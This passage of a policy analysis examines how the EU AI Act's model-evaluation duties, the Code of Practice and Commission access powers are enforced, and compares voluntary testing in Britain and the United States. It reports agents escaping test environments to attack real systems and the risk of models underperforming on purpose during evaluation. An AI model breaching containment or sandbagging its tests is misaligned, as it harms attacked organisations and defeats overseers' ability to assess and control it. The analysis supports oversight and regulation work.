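His rules on independence are meant to allow recruitment from the companies without letting the companies influence the results. An appointed evaluator could have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose models. These ties include research funding and free computing, which the Commission's draft criteria on independence do not mention. But until 2 August 2028, past ties would not count against anyone, so an engineer could leave OpenAI and start evaluating for the EU at once. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous twelve months would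 rule a candidate out. Evaluators would also have to publish their interests from the past three years, and they could not join a provider for twelve months after their appointment ended.

The European Medicines Agency bars recent employees of drug companies from its scientific committees for three years, so Uuk's rules would be fairly mild by comparison. But drug regulators can choose from a far larger group of experts. The ban on joining a provider afterwards could make recruitment much harder for the AI Office, because a specialist who spends two years on a public salary would then have to wait another year before joining some of the best-paying employers. The Commission could pay evaluators during that year, though this would add to the cost of each post.

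Uuk's timetable depends on how quickly the field grows. He expects there to be enough independent evaluators by August 2028 for the stricter rules to work. A programme that began in January 2027 would have nineteen months to train them.

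## How far the EU's obligations depend on evaluation methods

The EU made evaluation a legal duty before anyone had settled how to do it. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to providers of systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models that the Act regulates most strictly because of their capabilities and reach. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

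Under Article 55(1)(a), providers must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Act does not specify any protocol or tool, or who decides what the state of the art is.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, fills some of the gap. Independent experts led the nine-month drafting, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign must show compliance in some other adequate way. In either case, the Commission would fine a provider for breaking the Act, not the Code.

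### What counts as state of the art

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models currently accept as the best available. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors use the same one. But the definition doesn't specify which methods are at the forefront, and the companies run many of the most advanced tests themselves.

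A provider may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a small model can't answer basic chemistry questions, its provider hardly needs an expensive study of whether it helps people make nerve gas. If a model can answer them, the provider initially judges whether the evidence is conclusive.

Appendix 3 of the Code sets three standards of rigour. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. A provider might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs and a check that the model did not see the questions in training. External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

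The appendix also requires testers to elicit the model's abilities with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it and the tools its ordinary users will probably have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. A company assessing a dangerous ability could not rely on a basic harness if criminals could easily build a better one. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that the choice of harness can determine the result.

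Other parts of Appendix 3 are much easier to check. Evaluation teams need people with relevant expertise, which they might show with a doctorate, a widely used test they developed or three years' work in the field. They need enough computing power to repeat their runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

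Twenty business days may be enough to adapt and run an existing suite of tests, but not to create one, which Apollo Research estimates takes months. The Code says that the time should depend on how new the method is. But while a regulator can easily prove that a team had only ten days, it would find it much harder to prove that a team with twenty needed sixty.

External validity is the hardest standard to meet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results generalise much beyond the settings of the test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of models working together. If they are right, even the best available test may fail the Code's standard.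 A provider whose test fell short could then say, perhaps truthfully, that it had used state-of-the-art methods.

### The duty to find an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test its model. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. It must also know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, and be able to protect confidential information.

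A provider doesn't need an outside test if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The Code suggests searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

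The second exception makes the duty depend on the supply of evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have the model tested where evaluators are plentiful, but only to advertise for them where there are none. Specialised outside auditors are scarce enough that companies can plausibly claim the exception.

By a rough calculation, the EU might need about 15 specialist teams to evaluate models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. The Code names four risks that every provider must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If ten providers each released four models a year that needed a full assessment, and each risk needed a different specialist team, there would be 160 assignments a year. A team that works 220 days a year and spends 20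 days on each assignment can complete 11, so 160 assignments would keep about 15 teams fully occupied. The EU would need more teams if companies released their models at the same time, as competitors often do.

The chairs also warned that, according to estimates, hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for providers to contest their status. If it did neither, many more providers would be looking for the same evaluators.

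The exception has some protection against abuse. A provider that uses it has to justify doing so in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks that it sends to the AI Office. The office could ask to see the advertisement and the replies. It would find it harder to challenge a provider that advertised properly but offered terms no good evaluator would accept, such as a very low fee. The Code requires providers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, which would help the office argue that the search was not genuine.

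The exception was reasonable because without it, a shortage of evaluators would have blocked every new systemic-risk model from the EU market, including fairly safe ones. It also lets governments tighten the law without amending it, because each qualified team they train or fund makes it harder for a provider to claim that it could not find one.

### What the existing tests cover

Providers also need tests for the right risks. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues examined how well widely used benchmarks match the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code. After checking that a language model's judgements were reliable, they used it to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by what each one tested.

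More than half of the relevant questions were about hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The first version of the paper put coverage at 0.4% for loss of control and 0.8% for cyber offence, two of the four risks that every provider must examine.

These figures show that a provider could run many famous benchmarks and still learn almost nothing about loss of control. Tests for it do exist, however. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has its own benchmark for self-replication. Counting questions also gives more weight to subjects that suit short questions. One task in which an agent spends hours trying to escape from a computer may reveal more than a thousand quiz questions do, but it would count as one item.

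The Code allows for this by listing other methods, including attacks on the model, simulations and human uplift studies. It also requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. A provider that relied only on standard benchmarks to test for loss of control would probably fall short of the Code. The AI Office could show this from a list of the provider's tests, but it would find it harder to show which tests the provider should have run instead.

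### How much testing is proportionate

The Code requires scrutiny proportionate to the risk. Providers can use lighter tests, which need not meet the requirements of Appendix 3, at chosen points during development. They must do a full assessment before placing a model on the market, but need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports.

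The largest reduction in work is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, because the provider can skip the outside evaluation for any risk where the model qualifies. A provider may treat a new model this way for a particular risk if it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model scores at most negligibly higher than an older reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and there is no other known reason to expect more danger.

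This is sensible for a company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But the comparison can show that further tests are unnecessary only if the benchmarks are fairly good. If both models solve nearly every problem on a test, it can no longer show that the newer one is more capable. If the test covers biology questions but not laboratory work, it can miss that the newer model may be much better at laboratory work, which is the part that matters.

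Proportionality raises a similar difficulty for the riskiest models. The amount of testing should depend on how dangerous a model is, but nobody knows that before testing it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring safety margins that allow for poor elicitation and for safeguards that people get around. It also refers to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act on a serious risk before the science is complete. But the Code does not specify how wide the margins should be, so a provider and the AI Office could both accept the principle and still disagree about whether another month of testing was justified.

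### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, either to check compliance when a provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure.

The regulation gives the Commission far more access than evaluators usually have. The Commission may demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This can include every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

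The Commission may also order the company to disable any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. A company that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, or work out which abilities worried the regulator. In voluntary testing, evaluators often have to trust the company not to look at what they do.

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call or from a standing list. It can also choose members of the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent specialists, without a call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Providers may object to an expert who lacks the qualities the Act requires.

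These independence rules are looser than the ones Uuk proposed. A recent conflict of interest does not automatically rule an expert out, and the regulation does not stop an evaluator from joining a provider straight after the appointment. This makes recruitment easier while evaluators are scarce, but a company that lost a case could more easily claim that the expert was biased.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The Commission could therefore act on a preliminary test that would not justify a fine.

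Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine companies for refusing access or supplying misleading information, without having to prove anything about the model's abilities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

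Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

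When the AI Office sent its first requests for information that August, it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

More than 30 companies, including several in China, received requests, Rhein-Zeitung reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the office had asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The companies had replied, and the office was still analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

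By then the office was also looking into incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Commission officials had said in the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the first incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But in November Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

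On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

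It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that specialists therefore think the Act does not apply. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a Commission official's view that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

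OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. But the Code can't extend the Act, so a court might find that the companies had broken a voluntary commitment but not the law. Reading the Act narrowly, to exclude development, would leave a large gap, because a model can be at its most dangerous during a test in which evaluators have removed its safeguards and told it to carry out attacks.

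Published accounts up to early December describe requests for information, but no fines or formal model evaluations by the Commission. This is not surprising, since the office has a small evaluation unit and its powers had begun only four months earlier. On 23 November, the scientific panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations should cover. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that the AI Office has issued a European Commission *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models, and that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

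Three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers want faster progress. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

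### A dispute over the state of the art

A hypothetical case shows what the Commission could establish with existing methods. A provider tests a model on 100 hacking challenges, allowing one attempt at each, and the model solves 20. Under the provider's safety framework, a score of 50 would put the model in a higher risk tier and require stronger safeguards. The provider releases the model without those safeguards. Six months later, the Commission demands access, and its experts test the model on 100 similar challenges. With a better harness and ten attempts at each challenge, the model solves 60.

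The difference is far too large to be chance, so the Commission can prove that the model is more capable than the provider reported. But to show a breach of Article 55(1)(a), it has to prove that the provider's test fell short of the state of the art when the provider ran it.

| Point in dispute | What the provider could show | What the Commission could show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Qualifications and a work log | Gaps in those records |
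| A better method existed | No one had published it at the time of the test | An earlier publication, or use by another tester |
| The provider should have used it | It was unreliable, or unsuited to this model | It was affordable and other testers trusted it |
| Attackers could do as well | No known attacker had such tools | Criminals were already using similar ones |
| The model was dangerous | Solving the challenges does not mean it can attack real companies | The score was above the provider's own limit |

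When the better method became available would probably matter most. If researchers had published the harness a year before the test and two government institutes were using it, the provider would struggle to call its own test state of the art. If the Commission's experts had invented the harness for this evaluation, the provider would have a good defence, even though its result was wrong. The issue of the ten attempts is easier to settle, because a provider should know that attackers can try more than once.

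The provider's documentation could help either side. The Code requires signatories to record their key decisions and, if they rely on a best-practice or state-of-the-art method, to justify the choice when the AI Office asks. A provider would be in a strong position if it had considered the better harness and rejected it for sound reasons, but not if it had rejected it because the model scored too high.

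Martino Lena argues that providers still make many important choices themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She says they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. Signatories to the Code already have a partial duty to disclose such choices, but only when the AI Office asks. A common list of choices would make it easier to compare a provider with its competitors, but a court could not determine from it which choice was right.

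In the last row of the table, the Commission has the stronger case only because the provider had set a limit of 50. The Code requires providers to define measurable risk tiers and justify them. A provider that had chosen 70 would still be within its own limit, and the Commission would have to argue that 70 was too high. Neither side could prove much about where the limit should be, because there is no agreed method for converting a score on hacking challenges into a probability of serious harm.

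The case would also be weaker if the scores were closer. If the provider had measured 44 and the Commission 53, with one attempt each on different sets of 100 challenges, the gap could easily be due to chance. The Commission would need many more challenges or repeated runs to show that the model was really above the limit.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider could ask to see the evidence, and disclosing it might expose secret test questions. The regulation lets the Commission show unredacted documents only to outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider names and who promise not to share them. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document. But a fine that relied heavily on a test the provider's experts could not examine would be vulnerable in court.

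Official guidance could narrow the dispute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the rules' ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with the practice of other safety-critical industries, then gives a checklist. A similar report on "state of the art" would be useful but would need frequent revision, because test methods change faster than company structures.

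Under the Code, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable has been materially undermined. One example the Code gives is a material improvement in evaluation methods. So even if the provider's original test was the best available at the time, the Commission could send the provider the result of a better one and ask for a new assessment. This may do more for public safety than a fine, but it requires the Commission to have a better test than the provider, or access to someone who does.

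### What the AI Office can enforce without mature methods

The duties in the Act and the Code differ greatly in how much they depend on measuring a model.

| Duty | What the Commission would have to show | Possible with today's methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Send a Model Report and keep records | Something is missing, late or false | Yes |
| Give the Commission the access it orders | The provider refused or obstructed it | Yes |
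| Report serious incidents on time | The provider knew and did not report | Yes |
| Look for outside evaluators | The search was late or not genuine | Yes, in clear cases |
| Have safeguards that resist attack | Testers can get past them | Often |
| Evaluate at the state of the art | A better method was available | Only in clear cases |
| Keep systemic risk acceptable | The risk is too high | Rarely |

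The Code sets precise deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An official can check these deadlines against the company's records without running any tests. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and according to Virkkunen, this has already happened.

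Documentation is useful even when officials can't yet judge the tests it describes. Signatories must send the AI Office all results relevant to understanding a model's risks, with an account of how they ran and scored each evaluation. They must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. A specialist reading those examples might find that the model had misunderstood the instructions or refused to answer, which would make a low score poor evidence of its ability.

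Enforcement is easier against weak safeguards than against low test scores, because one successful attack can prove that a protection fails. The British institute's staff have repeatedly found such attacks. But no protection is perfect, so deciding whether a particular attack shows that the provider's safeguards were inadequate still takes judgement. If the office's testers fail to break in, that does not prove that nobody else can.

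The duty to evaluate at the state of the art is enforceable against a company that tests almost nothing, ignores one of the four named risks or gives its evaluation team only three days. It is much harder to enforce against a competent company that makes favourable but defensible choices, and most companies with the strongest models are competent. The duty to keep risk acceptable is even harder to enforce, because enforcement requires both a reliable measurement and an agreed limit.

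If the EU had waited for mature evaluation methods before passing the Act, it would have gone without the duties that already work, including access that voluntary arrangements had not secured. This supports the view that legislators need not wait for evaluation capacity. But the Commission can't yet confidently enforce the duties that bear most directly on whether a model is safe, so the Act is also good evidence that passing a law does not remove the need to build that capacity.

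The Commission has some time to catch up, because it can fine a provider up to five years after a breach, and a request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A provider that tests a model badly in December 2026 could still face a fine in 2031 or later. The Commission would have to judge the test by the methods available in 2026, and it might not have the model to test again. The Code requires providers to keep their documentation for ten years after release, but it does not require them to keep the model.

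## Whether voluntary testing prepares for mandatory oversight

Britain and the United States started with testing, whereas the EU passed its law first. Both governments have employed testers for years, but neither has passed a law that requires a company to hand over a model. If the option-value argument is right, their voluntary testing should make binding rules easier to adopt and enforce.

### What the companies have agreed to

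OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. These memoranda of understanding, which had no legal force, let the U.S. AI Safety Institute evaluate the companies' models before and after release, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026 both companies renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five as every major American developer, although Meta was not among them.

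Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations through a national security group called the TRAINS Taskforce. When CAISI announced the agreements, it listed their aims as sharing information, understanding what models can do and "driving voluntary product improvements". A company that learns of a weakness from CAISI therefore decides for itself whether to fix it.

President Trump added a second arrangement by executive order in June 2026. The order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That limit is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the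 EU's Code describes as suitable for most evaluations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that if the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Outsiders cannot yet examine the procedure. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released it in September.

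Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary agreements. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, and Anthropic's later models. But in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

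Later in September, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

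The Americans changed their minds within weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). When a reporter asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

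In early December 2026 the arrangements stood as follows.

| | British institute | American centre | American executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Developers of models that the NSA selects, if they agree |
| Access | Before release | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Before trusted partners get the model |
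| Time | Varies; under a week in one case | Not specified in the announcement | Up to 30 days |
| Publication | Publishes findings | Stopped publishing in 2026 | Classified test, unpublished procedure |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

For a few weeks, Britain had the staff, the tools and the money but could not count on getting the models. A request from another government was enough to cause this, and no company had to break a promise. A British law might not have helped. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a ban would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. An American law would have more effect, since the companies are based in the United States.

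The American centre, by contrast, has had secure access to models but an insecure position in government. It has no permanent basis in law, and a voluntary programme can lose its leaders and stop publishing without anyone repealing a law. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had given up his shares in Anthropic to take it, but White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to the company. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, ABC News reported.

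### How much the testers can see

A company can share a model as promised and still not give evaluators enough to test it properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access lets evaluators give the model tasks and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine all of the model's internal calculations and train it further. Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels and match each to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice.

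| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be enough | Standard in the EU Code, on their reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative methods |

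When developers give the American centre a model without safeguards, the centre's staff can find out what the model will do if it never refuses, but it may still be a black box that they can't look inside. If the model does badly on a set of biology tasks, black-box evaluators can try other prompts, while white-box evaluators can also train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it had the ability all along.

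Time is often the tightest limit. The British institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the 20 working days in the EU Code. A week leaves evaluators little time to investigate a strange result or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or work out details of the model's design, and one who visits several companies might carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack. Even honest evaluators take up staff time.

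Charnock and colleagues think other industries have found ways to manage most of these risks. Auditors in those industries work with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, records of who opened which file, and a member of the company's staff who handles their requests. Some technical remedies are less mature. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that protect each side's secrets, still need everyone involved to be online at once. Edwards reported that the American centre began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

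Charnock and colleagues suggest the deepest level of access for cases where a release depends on the result (last row of the table). Today's government testers only advise, so they can manage with less. A regulator that could stop a release would need more access than voluntary testing has usually provided, and its staff would have had little practice using it. Voluntary agreements would prepare regulators better if they included white-box tests on a few models now, even where nobody expected to find a danger.

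### The tests that went wrong

In July 2026 the British institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems or people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The frequency of these events can't be estimated without the total number of runs, but government testers evidently had the problem as well as companies.

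Some of these tests were misconfigured, so agents meant to practise on imitation targets could reach real ones. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation that encouraged models to attempt advanced hacking. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained access to files on a government website.

Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of its models from 23 July and later resumed them. This was a sensible precaution, but it left a company to decide when outsiders could test for one of the most serious risks. Legislators who required a cyber evaluation before every release would have to decide whether releases could continue while testing was suspended. If they could, a company could avoid a test by suspending it. If they could not, the company would have a strong incentive to repair its test environment, but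 also some incentive to declare it repaired too soon.

Two months later Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator who receives a finished model for a week sees very little of how the company trains and tests its models. Someone who works inside the company might notice a badly sealed test environment before an agent escapes. Embedding would also relieve the shortage of time and information that Charnock and colleagues describe.

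Embedded evaluators would still work by invitation, and the pledges don't give any government a right to the evaluators' findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want legal backing for this kind of work. In a November essay, he proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

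### Twenty jurisdictions, six binding provisions

Other governments have also built up testing faster than they have passed laws about it. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules, guidance, strategies and draft laws of twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. As of 30 July 2026, they found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI across sixteen of the jurisdictions, but only six of those provisions were in binding law.

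Only two of the six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. The paper is inconsistent about the South Korean article, since its abstract counts no binding evaluation duty on a model developer outside the EU. Of the other four, one requires auditors to check impact assessments of AI in Brazil's courts, and another concerns an assessment that the EU's AI Office carries out itself.

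Most of the 136 provisions let the people responsible for a system check it themselves. Ninety mention self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party. Twenty-three create institutes, test environments or toolkits without requiring any testing. Britain, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU have all taken this approach, which Schwab and colleagues call "capacity first, obligation deferred".

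The provisions also rarely specify what counts as passing a test. Twenty-one name safety testing, and most of these set no threshold or failure condition. Only two of the 136 mention human uplift testing, and one of them describes the British institute's own approach. A government that turned such a provision into a legal duty could check whether a company had run a test, but it would have no standard for judging the result.

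Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the bodies outside the EU mainly lack authority rather than ability. This probably overstates their ability, since most are short of staff and access, but the finding about legal authority is clear.

Because the study counts provisions, a paragraph in a strategy document weighs as much as an article in a statute, and a government that publishes many guidelines will score highly. The study is also a snapshot, and most of the institutes are too young for it to show whether capacity leads to law after five or ten years. It does show that none of the governments in the sample that started with an institute had given it powers by the middle of 2026, and that the one evaluation body with powers got them from a law that came before its test methods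 were ready.

Some governments get companies to follow testing requirements without passing a law. Japan makes its testing requirements a condition of selling generative AI to the government, with a new check after each major update. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This works on companies that want a ministry's business or goodwill, but is less effective with foreign developers that need neither.

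### Has a law ever taken over a voluntary practice?

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a partial precedent. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Several had already done so voluntarily, which let legislators see what was practical before making it compulsory. But the law did not make testing by outside evaluators compulsory. Developers must disclose how far such evaluators were involved, but they do not have to involve any.

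In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill follows the outline of Trump's executive order, with the NSA reviewing powerful models for 30 days before release, but developers would have to take part and hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

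The bill is evidence that voluntary arrangements can give legislators a model to copy, but only weak evidence that they lead to laws, because Congress has not passed it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

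British MPs have drawn a similar lesson from their own institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop dangerous development. The committee wants a law in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit releases (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

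The government has not adopted the plan. On 1 December, three years after the institute opened, the prime minister was still asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

American states have favored private auditors over government testers. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. A register would help with the shortage of qualified evaluators, and certification would create demand for them, but neither would give a public institute access to models.

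Congress could end this state experiment early. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would have stopped states from adding obligations on third-party audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

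The same article describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured tests. The bill would not cover the breach that prompted it, which started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Its drafters might have set different limits if they had consulted people who run such tests, which is one way that evaluation capacity could improve a law before it passes.

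### Has voluntary testing displaced law?

The best evidence that voluntary testing displaces mandatory oversight comes from Washington in the spring of 2026. In early May there were reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. A day later the administration announced the new voluntary agreements. The executive order that followed in June expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Officials may have decided that voluntary access gave them what they needed.

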